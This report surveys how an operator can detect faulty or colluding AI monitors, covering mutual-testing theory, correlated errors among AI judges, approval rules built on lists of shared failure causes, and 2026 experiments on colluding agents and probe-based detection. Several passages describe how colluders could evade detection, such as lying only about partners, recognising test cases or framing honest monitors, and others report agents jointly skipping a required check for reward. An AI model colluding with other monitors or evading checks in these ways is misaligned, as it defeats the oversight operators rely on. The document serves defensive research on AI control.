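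An operator that can replace monitors one at a time needs fewer tests. Suppose five monitors sit in a circle, each tests only the next, and at most two are faulty. If A clears B, B clears C, and C accuses D, then D must be faulty. If D were sound, C would be faulty for accusing it, B for clearing C, and A for clearing B, which makes three faulty monitors. Preparata and colleagues proved that a single circle always exposes at least one faulty unit, if there is one, when it has five units with at most two faulty or seven with at most three. The required circle grows faster than the number of faults, and six faults require 17 units.

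### Five monitors and six monitors

Suppose monitors A to E all test one another, and the method has to work for up to two faulty monitors. If D and E are faulty, A, B and C clear one another and accuse D and E. Three monitors that all clear one another must be either all honest or all faulty, because an honest monitor would not clear a faulty one. At most two monitors are faulty, so these three are honest and their accusations are true. D and E cannot form such a group of three, because no honest monitor will clear them.

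Now suppose C joins D and E. The three colluders clear one another and accuse A and B, and the operator receives these reports:

| Tester | On A | On B | On C | On D | On E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | honest | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| B | honest | – | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| C | faulty | faulty | – | honest | honest |
| D | faulty | faulty | honest | – | honest |
| E | faulty | faulty | honest | honest | – |

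The table could look exactly the same if C, D and E were honest and A and B were colluding. Because C, D and E clear one another, the rule classifies those three as honest and A and B as faulty. The operator can't tell from the reports that the number of colluders exceeds the limit of two, so C, D and E, the actual colluders, have used the method to remove the only honest monitors.

The operator does get a warning when six monitors split three against three. Suppose A, B and C clear one another and accuse D, E and F, while D, E and F clear one another and accuse A, B and C. A system of six monitors still tolerates only t = 2 faulty ones, but two or fewer faulty monitors could not have produced these reports. Either A, B and C are faulty, or D, E and F are, or all six are. The operator has detected that at least three monitors are faulty but cannot identify any of them.

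The same thing can happen in a group of five if the colluders let one of their own be exposed. Suppose C accuses everyone, and D and E clear each other and accuse A, B and C. The honest A and B clear each other and accuse C, D and E. The operator can tell that more than two monitors are faulty. If it assumes that exactly three are, it can identify C as faulty, but the other two could be either A and B or D and E. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) uses this construction to prove that when honest members are not a majority, no method is guaranteed to identify even one honest member from the reports.

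Monitors that accuse each other may therefore be on the same side. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2018) discusses earlier work that assumed corrupt members always vouch for one another, since none of them wants to be exposed. It points out that corrupt members with a common goal may do better by betraying one another if this keeps the investigator from finding anyone honest.

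### Large groups with few tests

Identifying every faulty monitor in a group of 1,000, where up to 499 may be faulty, takes at least 499,000 tests, because at least 499 others must test each monitor. Alon and colleagues found that the operator can identify almost every monitor with far fewer tests. The number of tests per monitor depends on what fraction of the monitors the operator is willing to leave unidentified, and it does not grow with the size of the group.

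The tests have to follow a pattern that mathematicians call an expander. In an expander, any small set of monitors has more neighbours outside the set than it has members, and there are links between any two sets that are large enough. Random patterns usually have these properties if each monitor has enough links. When neighbours test each other, the method works like this:

1. The operator keeps a link only if the two monitors clear each other. They must then be of the same kind, so every connected cluster is either entirely honest or entirely faulty.
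2. The pattern is so well connected that nearly all the honest monitors end up in one cluster. If the operator accepts up to 5% unidentified and more than 550 of the 1,000 monitors are honest, this cluster has more than 500 members. It must be honest, because a majority of the group is.
3. The honest cluster's reports on its neighbours then settle the status of all but fewer than 50 monitors.

If honest monitors outnumber faulty ones by only one, the reports still contain enough information to identify almost everyone. But finding the answer can take impractically long in a large group. Alon and colleagues prove that no fast method works in general if P and NP differ, as a famous conjecture in computer science holds. A group of seven is small enough for the operator to check every combination.

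A poorly connected pattern of tests can fail even when faulty monitors are rare. Suppose 100 monitors sit in a circle and each tests its two neighbours. Colluders take over every tenth seat, dividing the other monitors into ten blocks of nine, and also take over one whole block. The colluders between blocks accuse both neighbours. Members of every block, including the corrupt one, clear one another and accuse the colluders between blocks. Since all ten blocks send the same reports, any of them could be the corrupt one. At least 81 of the 100 monitors are honest, but the operator cannot be sure that any particular monitor is. The attack requires colluders to accuse one another, because the corrupt block and the colluders on either side of it must send the same reports as the rest of the circle.

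Jin and colleagues studied patterns of who tests whom that the investigator cannot change. Every pattern has a critical number, the fewest corrupt members that can prevent the investigator from identifying any honest member with certainty. If there are no more than half that many, a fast method always finds an honest member, whose reports can then help to identify others. The attacker has a harder task in choosing whom to corrupt. Under a standard but unproven assumption, no fast method can get within any fixed multiple of the critical number for every pattern. This difficulty would give a group of seven little protection, because an attacker could try every combination.

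Jin and colleagues also give reasons why corruption is still common in practice: honest auditors make mistakes, the central investigator may be corrupt, and the most powerful bodies may have no outside auditors. Their example of the last is a triangle of president, congress and houses that audit only one another. An operator would create a similar closed group by letting only a supplier's own monitors test that supplier's monitors, for instance to protect trade secrets.

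### Honest mistakes and well-timed lies

The results so far all assume that an honest tester is always right. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) describes a test in the Preparata–Metze–Chien model as a procedure complete enough to determine whether the tested unit is faulty. Such a procedure may exist for a circuit that adds numbers, but when one AI model is asked whether another has judged a piece of code sensibly, its answer is only a second judgement, which could also be wrong even if the model is honest.

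These judgements are often wrong. *JudgeBench* uses hard comparisons to test AI models that grade other models' answers, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that its 32 original judges were right between 54% and 84% of the time. Rating another monitor may be easier or harder than those comparisons, but suppose an honest monitor is right 80% of the time. In the group of five with D and E faulty, the three honest monitors make 12 reports. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are correct is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Usually at least one honest monitor would accuse another honest one or clear a colluder, and the exact rules would then fail or name the wrong monitors.

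If A says that B answered a question correctly and C says that B did not, we still know that A or C is wrong, as long as the question has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes alarms based on this logic. They need no answer key, but they cannot identify which judge is at fault. They can also miss errors, since A and C could agree and both be wrong. The alarms are less useful for detecting collusion than for detecting error, because honest monitors that are right 80% of the time would often set them off.

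Faulty testers can also choose when to lie. Alon and colleagues mention that a corrupt member may report accurately on some neighbours to build up a truthful record. A colluding monitor could grade its peers correctly for months and lie only about its partners. It could also judge every test case correctly and wrongly approve only the one back door it is meant to let through. Honest testers would then accurately report that it had passed every test, so no arrangement of tests would expose it.

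### Working with probabilities

Because tests are imperfect, engineers also developed methods that are probably, but not certainly, right. *Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems* (Lee and Shin, 1994) favors them because more than 80% of faults in real computers come and go, so a faulty part can easily pass a test.

Diks and Pelc (1993), in *Fast diagnosis of multiprocessor systems with random faults*, assume that each unit is faulty with probability p, independently of the others. Honest testers never accuse an honest unit but notice a fault in a faulty unit only with probability q per test. Faulty testers may lie as they please. The units form groups, every member tests every other member of its group k times, and a tester accuses a unit that fails even one of those tests. The method then names a unit as faulty if a majority of its group accuses it. To make this work, k has to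 satisfy

p + (1 − q)ᵏ < 1/2.

The left-hand side is an upper limit on the chance that a given tester fails to accuse a faulty unit, either because the tester is faulty too or because the unit passed all k tests. If p is 0.3 and a faulty unit misbehaves in half its tests, three tests are enough. The number rises to eight if the unit misbehaves in one test in five, and to 161 if it misbehaves in one in a hundred. A colluder that recognises tests and never misbehaves in them has a q of 0, so no number of tests is enough. The method also needs p to be below 1/2, which is a probabilistic form of the honest-majority requirement. Diks and Pelc say that no reliable diagnosis is possible otherwise.

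Accusing a monitor after one failed test would be dangerous because AI testers sometimes fail honest monitors. If an honest tester wrongly fails an honest monitor in 5% of tests, the chance of at least one false failure in eight tests is about 34%.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) and *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) both allow honest members to err in either direction. In Alweiss's version of the network problem, an honest member answers each question correctly with a fixed probability, and the investigator may ask the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer. The number of questions needed to classify almost everyone grows in proportion to n when there is a clear honest majority, but in proportion to n log n when the majority is bare, because corrupt members can imitate honest error by telling the truth as often as honest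 members get things wrong.

Repeating a test works here because each answer is drawn independently. An AI monitor may misunderstand a case in the same way every time, so asking it about that case 20 times might only repeat the mistake. An operator would do better to ask about 20 different cases, although a model can also have a weakness that affects all of them.

The methods also need probabilities that nobody knows. Lee and Shin call the lack of reliable values an important unsolved problem, and they consider the assumption that test results are independent a second serious limitation. They also ran several methods on one deliberately awkward set of reports about nine processors. Different methods classified two, three or four processors as faulty, and one classified all nine as faulty when its threshold was too low.

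Changing the assumed probabilities can reverse the conclusion about which monitors are faulty. In the table of five monitors, either A and B are faulty or C, D and E are. If each monitor is faulty with probability 10%, independently of the others, and colluders always report in this way, the odds are nine to one that A and B are the faulty group. But suppose C, D and E come from one supplier, with a 5% chance that an attacker has compromised all three and a 95% chance that none is compromised. The chance that only A and B are faulty is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.95%. The chance that only C, D and E are faulty is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 4.05%. The same reports now give odds of more than four to one that C, D and E are the faulty group.

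### Cases with known answers

An operator can settle a tie with evidence that doesn't come from the monitors. Suppose that, in the group of six, D, E and F approved a code change that A, B and C rejected. The operator runs the code in isolation and finds a back door. This result favours A, B and C, and the operator doesn't have to assume anything about how many monitors are honest.

Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how much evidence of this kind is needed in a related problem. A manager asks n workers to rate items, and only a fraction α of the workers are reliable, possibly less than half. The others may collude and may know how the reliable workers behave. The colluders can form a group that looks just like the reliable workers but prefers different items, so the manager can tell the groups apart only by rating some items itself.

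Their method relies on reliable workers roughly agreeing about which items are better, so that these workers form a cluster of about αn members. There can be at most 1/α clusters of that size. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items, compares each cluster with these ratings, and uses the cluster that matches best. The number of items the manager must rate depends on the accuracy required and on how rare good items are, but it does not increase with the number of workers. Mutual testing alone can never identify an honest minority with certainty, but if only a third of a large group of monitors were honest, an operator would have at most three clusters of that size to choose between.

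As a rough calculation for six monitors, suppose the two sides always vote as blocs, the operator checks only cases on which they disagreed, and the honest side is right in 80% of those. If the cases are independent, then after five checks there is a 94% chance that the honest side has been right more often than the other. After 11 checks, the chance is about 99%.

If the operator sends the monitors special test cases, colluders that recognise them can answer correctly. The operator can instead check a selection of real cases after the monitors have signed their verdicts, when colluders can no longer change their answers. Similarly, Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate items only after the workers have finished, so that dishonest workers cannot adapt to the manager's ratings.

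The choice of cases to check matters just as much. If colluders are capable models that lie only once in 1,000 cases, nearly all their disagreements with honest monitors will be over ordinary mistakes, and the colluders may be right more often. A random sample would then favour the colluders. This matters less for Steinhardt and colleagues, who aim to find good items, because a dishonest worker who rates almost everything correctly does little harm there, whereas a monitor that approves a single back door can do a great deal of harm. The operator should therefore concentrate its checks on cases where a wrong approval would help an attacker most, even if these take more work to investigate.

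Some cases have no answer to check against. Steinhardt and colleagues note that questions with known answers make little sense for open-ended tasks with several equally good results, and judging whether an e-mail is appropriate may be such a task. The answer key can also be wrong, especially if another AI model wrote it. Corrada-Emmanuel treats a doubtful key as one more test taker. If two judges agree with each other but not with the key, one cannot tell by logic alone whether the key or the judges are wrong. The most useful keys therefore come from a different kind of source, such as running the code or asking the payee's bank.

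Even a reliable key shows only which monitors were wrong, not whether they colluded. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of ten AI judges overlapped so much that the ten were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. D, E and F could therefore have missed the same back door without colluding.

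## Monitors that fail together for a common reason

A limit of "at most t of n" works best when monitors fail independently. If each of seven monitors independently gives a wrong verdict on 5% of cases, three or more are wrong together on only about 0.4% of cases, so a group that tolerates two faults rarely exceeds its limit. But if E, F and G run the same base model and always make the same mistakes, three or more monitors are wrong together on just over 5% of cases, even though each monitor is as accurate as before.

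Models from different companies can also fail together if they share training data or rely on the same source of evidence. Zanolini treats three judges that read the same document as one monitor counted three times. These shared sources can also lead to the honest quorum problem that He and Yu describe, in which monitors approve an invalid action without breaking a rule.

### How often models make the same mistakes

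*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

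Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The 38 models they studied still shared more errors than chance would explain. The excess was about half as large for pairs of models whose free-form writing had the least structure in common, as measured with a file-compression program. An operator could use such a measure to choose monitors, which would reduce shared failure but not eliminate it.

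Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, scored similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike accurate models are. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

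They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. This complicates the mutual tests discussed earlier, because honest monitors with the same weakness will tend to clear one another, much as colluders would.

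Later studies of judging panels give similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Hard items explained little of this. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, none of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about these items. Some of the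 shared errors may therefore be defensible readings.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used tasks closer to a monitor's work. They collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on cases with known answers, including programs with planted faults. Asking one model several times added almost nothing, because it nearly always repeated its mistakes. The correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6 on both good and bad cases. That figure describes scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind the votes, so it isn't directly comparable with Kohli's.

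With equally accurate monitors and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the group grows. Here p is the accuracy of one monitor and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, the limit is about 14%, so an unlimited number of monitors would only reduce the error rate from 20% to 14%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that some error remains under similar assumptions even with the best possible way of combining the answers.

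A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

Shared evidence separately limits how much adding agents can improve an estimate. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) considers agents that all estimate something from the same source. Let σ² be the variance of the source's error, ν² the variance of each agent's error in reading it, and γ the correlation between two agents' reading errors. The precision of the agents' combined estimate cannot exceed 1/(σ² + γν²), however many agents there are, because adding agents averages out only the part of their reading errors that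 they do not share.

These averages help an operator deal with ordinary mistakes. Li and Hai, for example, chose the number of approvals required based on the relative losses from wrong approvals and wrong refusals, which cut losses on new cases by 13% compared with majority voting. Allowing for correlations increased the reduction to 16%. But an attacker can look for the case on which the most monitors fail, so the operator also needs to know which monitors can fail together, however rarely.

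### Listing the sets that may fail

A fail-prone system is a list of sets of monitors that may all be faulty at once. Any subset of a listed set may be faulty too. The rule "at most two of seven" is the special case in which the list contains all 21 pairs. If E, F and G share a model and the other four monitors have nothing in common, the list might instead be {E, F, G}, {A}, {B}, {C} and {D}.

The two thresholds from the start of the report then become conditions on the list:

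- On factual questions with one honest gateway, no two listed sets may together contain every monitor. This replaces n > 2f.
- On matters of judgement, no three listed sets may together contain every monitor. This replaces n > 3f.

Without the first condition, the gateway would face the same ambiguity as when six monitors split three against three. If sets X and Y together contained every monitor, the gateway could receive the same votes when the action is good and X is faulty as when the action is bad and Y is faulty.

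In the example with E, F and G, any three listed sets together contain at most five of the seven monitors, so both conditions hold. The group can therefore settle even matters of judgement, although three of its members may fail together. A rule that only counts monitors would have to allow for any three failing, which would require ten monitors.

The gateway uses the list to look for a kernel, a set of monitors that does not fit inside any listed set. If the list is right, every kernel has at least one honest member, so the gateway can accept a verdict on a factual question as soon as the monitors that signed it form a kernel. Two signatures from A and E are enough, but three from E, F and G are not, because those three monitors all belong to one listed set.

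### Nine monitors in a grid

Zanolini shows that a list can succeed where no vote count can. Nine monitors check a payment. They come from three model families, and each reads one of three sources:

| | Invoice | Vendor record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | A | B | C |
| Family 2 | D | E | F |
| Family 3 | G | H | I |

Suppose one whole family and all the readers of one source may fail together. If family 1 has a weakness and the invoice is false, five of the nine monitors (A, B, C, D and G) may be wrong, and a majority vote could approve a bad payment. Requiring six approvals prevents this, but the same five monitors could then block a good payment, since only four others are left to approve it. No approval threshold prevents both errors, because preventing the first requires a threshold of at least six and preventing the second requires a threshold of at most four.

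Giving some monitors more weight does not help. There are nine ways to combine one family with one source, and each monitor belongs to five of the resulting sets. Each set therefore holds five-ninths of the total weight on average, however the weights are assigned, and at least one set holds at least that much. The gateway would have to refuse when only the monitors in that set approve, and approve when only the remaining monitors do, even though the remaining monitors have less weight.

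The kernel rule works because it depends on where the approvals come from. The gateway approves a payment unless one row and one column together contain all the approvers. A, B, C, D and G fit in one row and one column, so the gateway rejects the bad payment. On a good payment, the other four monitors, E, F, H and I, belong to two families and read two sources. No row and column together contain all four, so their approvals are enough. Three approvals can also be enough if they come from three families and three sources, as with A, E and I.

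Any two of the listed sets leave at least one monitor out, so the grid meets the condition for factual questions. It fails the condition for judgements, because three families make up the whole group. For judgements, the operator would need four families and four sources, or 16 monitors. With a grid of that size, an ordinary vote would work for factual questions without the kernel rule, since a failure would affect only seven monitors.

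### Counting separate causes

To get the list, an operator can trace each monitor's evidence back to its origins, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) suggests. The paper defines an epistemic fault domain as the set of monitors that one underlying fault can affect, such as every monitor that relies on the same outdated log. The structural cut is the smallest number of faults whose domains together include enough monitors to approve an action. If three of five monitors must approve and three of the five read the same log, the cut is one.

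He and Yu prove that the cut can stay at one no matter how large the group is. Adding monitors without requiring more approvals can lower the cut but never raise it. Suppose that three of five monitors must approve, two read the same log, and the others have separate sources. A wrong approval then takes at least two faults. If the operator adds a sixth monitor that reads the same log, one fault is enough. Finding a hidden connection also never raises the cut, and can lower it. For example, two monitors may query different services that turn out to use the same database.

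One of He and Yu's test cases is a proposal to delete a copy of a database that is still in use. A monitoring service wrongly reports no activity, while network records and the database's own status show that it is in use. If three different models all read the faulty service, the cut is one. If one model runs three times with a different source each time, and two runs must approve, the cut is two, though this ignores faults in the model itself. In simulations, groups with a shared faulty source approved about 97% of unsafe actions, whether or not the models differed, while groups with separate sources approved 6.7%. He and Yu programmed the failure rates into the simulation, so these results check their calculations but do not show how real models behave. They have also published 120 tasks for testing real models.

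Two rules can have the same cut but withstand different failures. In the grid of nine, majority voting and the kernel rule both have a cut of two, because the failure of two families can defeat either rule, but only the kernel rule withstands the failure of one family and one source. The cut also covers only the causes on the operator's list. He and Yu advise treating unknown connections as shared, but a secret agreement between E, F and G would not appear in any record of where their evidence came from.

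### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The structural cut concerns only wrong approvals, but a group can also fail by refusing good actions. Zanolini keeps one list of the sets of monitors that may approve a bad action together and another of the sets that may refuse a good one together. Colluders belong on both lists because they can do either, but an honest monitor with a weakness may err in only one direction.

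Consider the sets of monitors that may wrongly refuse together and the sets that may wrongly approve together. A rule that never approves a bad action and never blocks a good one exists if and only if no set of the first kind, combined with a set of the second, includes every monitor. For example, suppose a group has three monitors, where A and B may both wrongly refuse and C may wrongly approve. If only C approves, the action may be good with A and B mistaken, or bad with C mistaken. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule can decide both correctly.

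Keeping the lists separate can save monitors. Suppose that any one of four monitors may wrongly approve and any two may wrongly refuse. A single list would have to include every pair, and two pairs make up the whole group, so no rule would seem to work. In fact, requiring two approvals works, because a bad action gets at most one and a good action gets at least two. In general, the group needs

n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1

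monitors, where a may only wrongly approve, r may only wrongly refuse, and b may do either. Seven monitors could therefore cope with one colluder, one honest monitor prone to wrong approvals and three prone to wrong refusals, if the gateway requires three approvals.

The most permissive safe rule is to approve an action unless all the monitors that approved it belong to a single set on the first list. This rule stays safe even if the operator has misjudged the second list, although it may then block good actions. In Zanolini's tests on payment approval, a rule of this kind blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at equal safety. However, the condition failed for the twelve AI monitors alone and held only after a conventional program that compares records was added.

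If more monitors are prone to wrong refusals than to wrong approvals, a refusal is weaker evidence than an approval. When monitors A, B and C refuse a payment that D and E approve, the three refusals may have a common cause, so an investigator should not assume that D and E are faulty just because they are outnumbered.

### Common cause or coordination

Monitors that fail together may not be colluding. Shared weaknesses are enough to explain the errors that Kohli's nine judges had in common, but an investigator who expected honest monitors to fail independently would see those errors as strong evidence of collusion.

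*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls distinguishing coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems. AI agents may produce nothing comparable to the meeting minutes or explicit agreements that human cartels sometimes leave. Low correlation does not rule out collusion, since colluders could add random variation to their behaviour.

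In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that agents given the same random identifier usually made the same choice without communicating. Each agent in a group of four had to decide whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one-third taking part. When all four saw the same identifier, 91% of the groups running GPT-6 Sol were unanimous, compared with 19% expected from independent choices. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 88% and 22%. The choices were consistent with agents treating the identifier as a number and taking part if it fell in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had a different identifier, the groups did about as well as if their members had chosen independently. Instructing agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the effect but did not remove it.

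An investigator can use this method by changing what the monitors share and running the case again. If E, F and G stop making the same mistake when each reads a different source, the shared source mattered. As with deleting a suspicious comment from the code, this narrows down the cause but doesn't show whether the monitors colluded, because colluders could have used something in the shared source as a signal. Ezaki and colleagues mention that shared identifiers might serve as cues for collusion, though they did not test this.

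The monitors have a stronger innocent explanation if the evidence was false and their verdict followed from it. Suppose E, F and G approved a payment because the vendor record contained the wrong account number. Any honest monitor would have done the same, and the investigator can confirm this by giving the record to a simple program that compares account numbers. The monitors may still have been colluding, but their votes are not evidence of it.

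He and Yu express the same idea with a formula. Let F₁ and F₂ record whether two monitors fail, and let Z record whether a known common cause is present. Then

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z]).

The last term is the part of the correlation that the common cause explains, and the term before it is what remains. Suppose two monitors read a source that is wrong in 10% of cases. Each monitor errs 80% of the time when the source is wrong and 5% of the time otherwise. If nothing else connects them, both err in about 6.6% of all cases, roughly four times as often as two independent monitors with the same overall error rate. In the cases where the source was wrong, both err 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8, the rate for independent errors, so the source explains the whole correlation.

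If both monitors erred in 75% of those cases, the known common cause would not account for all of their shared errors. The rest might come from coordination or from a second common cause that nobody had identified. Kim and colleagues found two models that gave almost identical wrong answers but had no known connection, so an investigator who knew only their developers would have had no innocent explanation. Comparing the suspects with other monitors of the same family, or with other monitors that read the same source, can narrow the possibilities.

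An operator can get more telling evidence by changing the monitors' reasons to coordinate while keeping the case the same. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes the similarity that models show anyway from the similarity they adopt in response to incentives, and uses experimental games to isolate the second. An operator could show E the same code change several times, sometimes telling it that F and G will also vote and sometimes that two unfamiliar monitors will. A shared blind spot should produce the same mistake either way, so it is a poor explanation if E approves the back door only when it is told that F and G will vote.

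This test can miss colluders that recognise it or that follow a fixed plan regardless of who else is voting. It can also give a false positive if an honest model becomes less careful when it expects particular monitors to check its work, so the operator should run the same comparison on monitors it trusts. Messages in which E, F and G arrange their votes would be more direct evidence, but finding none would not rule out collusion, since some plans need no messages.

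The distinction is hardest to apply when the common cause is a harmful tendency. Suppose E, F and G are copies of one model that learned in training to approve a certain kind of back door. They can all approve such a back door without communicating. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion as requiring communication, which may be indirect, such as observing what other agents have done. By that definition, the three copies are not colluding. The operator would still have good reason to stop using every copy of the model, including any that had never voted on a back door.

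## What experiments on colluding AI agents show

An operator who suspects monitors E, F and G of coordinating would want to know how readily AI models collude and how well an observer can detect it. Researchers tested both in 2026, mostly with groups of two to eight agents.

### Two agents and a rule they cannot follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, had pairs of AI agents check each other's work, without telling them to collude. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, reused the set-up with three newer models. The agents play a series of episodes and remember all the earlier ones. Each episode has four steps:

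1. Each agent does a task of its own, such as deciding whether a short program matches its specification.
2. The agents send each other evidence of their work in short messages.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete work log.
4. Each agent earns 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its own work correctly.

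The log never fits in the messages. In Cahyono's version, the log is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, and a message can hold only 200. An agent that obeys the rule must therefore always reject, but accepting usually earns more points.

An episode counts as collusive if the two agents accept each other's work. Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues saw this in 94% of runs across ten models. In some runs the agents agreed to do this in their messages, and in others one agent privately decided to relax the rule. The reward seems to trigger collusion, since none of the 45 pairs that Cahyono ran without a reward accepted each other's work in the same episode.

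### Whether this counts as collusion

Monitors collude in the strict sense when they coordinate towards a wrong outcome. These agents broke a rule, and a gateway that relayed their messages could prove it, because its records would show that an agent accepted without having received the full log. It is less clear that the agents coordinated, or that the outcome was wrong.

Some pairs coordinated openly. In one, a Gemini agent proposed that each agent accept the other's work whenever its conclusions seemed reasonable. But only nine of the 45 collusive histories that Cahyono studied began with such an agreement, and none of the 15 from GPT-6-Luna did. In the other 36, the same reward and the same impossible rule may have been a common cause of both agents' behavior. Some agents also kept accepting unverified work when paired with a new partner that refused to do so, which suggests that their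 behavior did not depend on a colluding partner.

The agents also had little reason to approve bad work, because they were rewarded for accurate verdicts. When Cahyono lifted the length limit and planted faults in one agent's work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. Smaller tests with GPT-6-Luna gave similar results. When an agent admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked its partner to accept it as a favour, the partner accepted 2 of 27 wrong answers. In another test, an auditor asked each agent whether the full log had arrived, and an honest "no" took 10 points from its partner. The colluding agents gave 60 answers and never lied.

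Cahyono calls the first joint acceptances a reasonable adaptation to a rule nobody could follow, and thinks the real problem is that they continue after the reward stops. The 94% figure shows that models will often drop a required check together when it keeps them from a reward. That should worry an operator, because a monitor that accepts summaries may also accept a misleading one. But the figure is weak evidence that the same models would conspire to approve a back door.

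### Reading collusion from internal activity

Researchers can get clearer cases by instructing agents to collude. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* does this in NARCBench, a benchmark first released in April 2026. A committee of four agents discusses a case and votes for one of two options. In the collusive runs, two of the agents have private instructions to push the worse option and hide that they are working together. The benchmark has 50 such scenarios, on subjects from organ transplants to audits. Its training data include only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders showed signs of coordinating and voted as instructed.

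The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it works). The probe learns from labelled examples to score colluders higher than honest agents. A simple rule then combines the four agents' scores, for instance by taking the highest. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

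The best method scored 1.00 on all four models tested when the committee scenarios came from subject areas left out of training. On different kinds of task, such as code review, the best method for each model scored between 0.72 and 0.93. These scores don't show how many honest runs would set off an alarm. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in at most 1% of honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive runs on the new tasks. Because there were only 36 honest runs, meeting the 1% limit required having no false alarms among them, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

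Detection was also harder in larger groups. For one model, the best AUROC on the new tasks fell from 0.88 with four agents to between 0.64 and 0.74 with eight, depending on how many colluded.

A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, and an operator may have none for a tactic that nobody foresaw. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, do without labels by comparing the agents with one another. They use a technique that translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say. Honest copies of one model in the same role should have similar words in mind, so to speak, while two colluders may share some that no other agent has. For each word, let gᵢⱼ measure how strongly agents i and j share it. In a group of N agents, the method, called J-PACT, gives the pair a score of

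gᵢⱼ − Σₖ (gᵢₖ + gⱼₖ) / (2(N − 2)),

where k runs over all the other agents and a negative result counts as zero. The second term is the average strength with which i and j share the word with outsiders. J-PACT averages the scores over many words, and the most suspicious pair sets the score for the whole group.

On the committee scenarios, J-PACT reached an average AUROC of 0.921 across four models, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. On the other tasks it scored 0.519, little better than guessing, compared with 0.729 for the probes. Molinari and Bettineschi explain that agents in those tasks have different roles, so two honest reviewers may share words that a developer does not use. The method would therefore suit several copies of one monitor doing the same job. It would not suit a group of monitors from several suppliers, because it can compare only copies of the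 same model.

Molinari and Bettineschi examined one model in detail. In 35 of 50 collusive runs, the two colluders shared words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse that no other agent had. In 4 of 50 honest runs, some pair of agents did the same.

Even when J-PACT detects collusion, it may not identify the colluders. If A and B collude in a group of four, the honest C and D may also share words that A and B lack, and the formula subtracts the same amount from both pairs' scores. The method can show that the group divides into these two pairs, but not which pair is colluding. Mutual testing has the same problem when monitors split evenly.

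### Readers of transcripts

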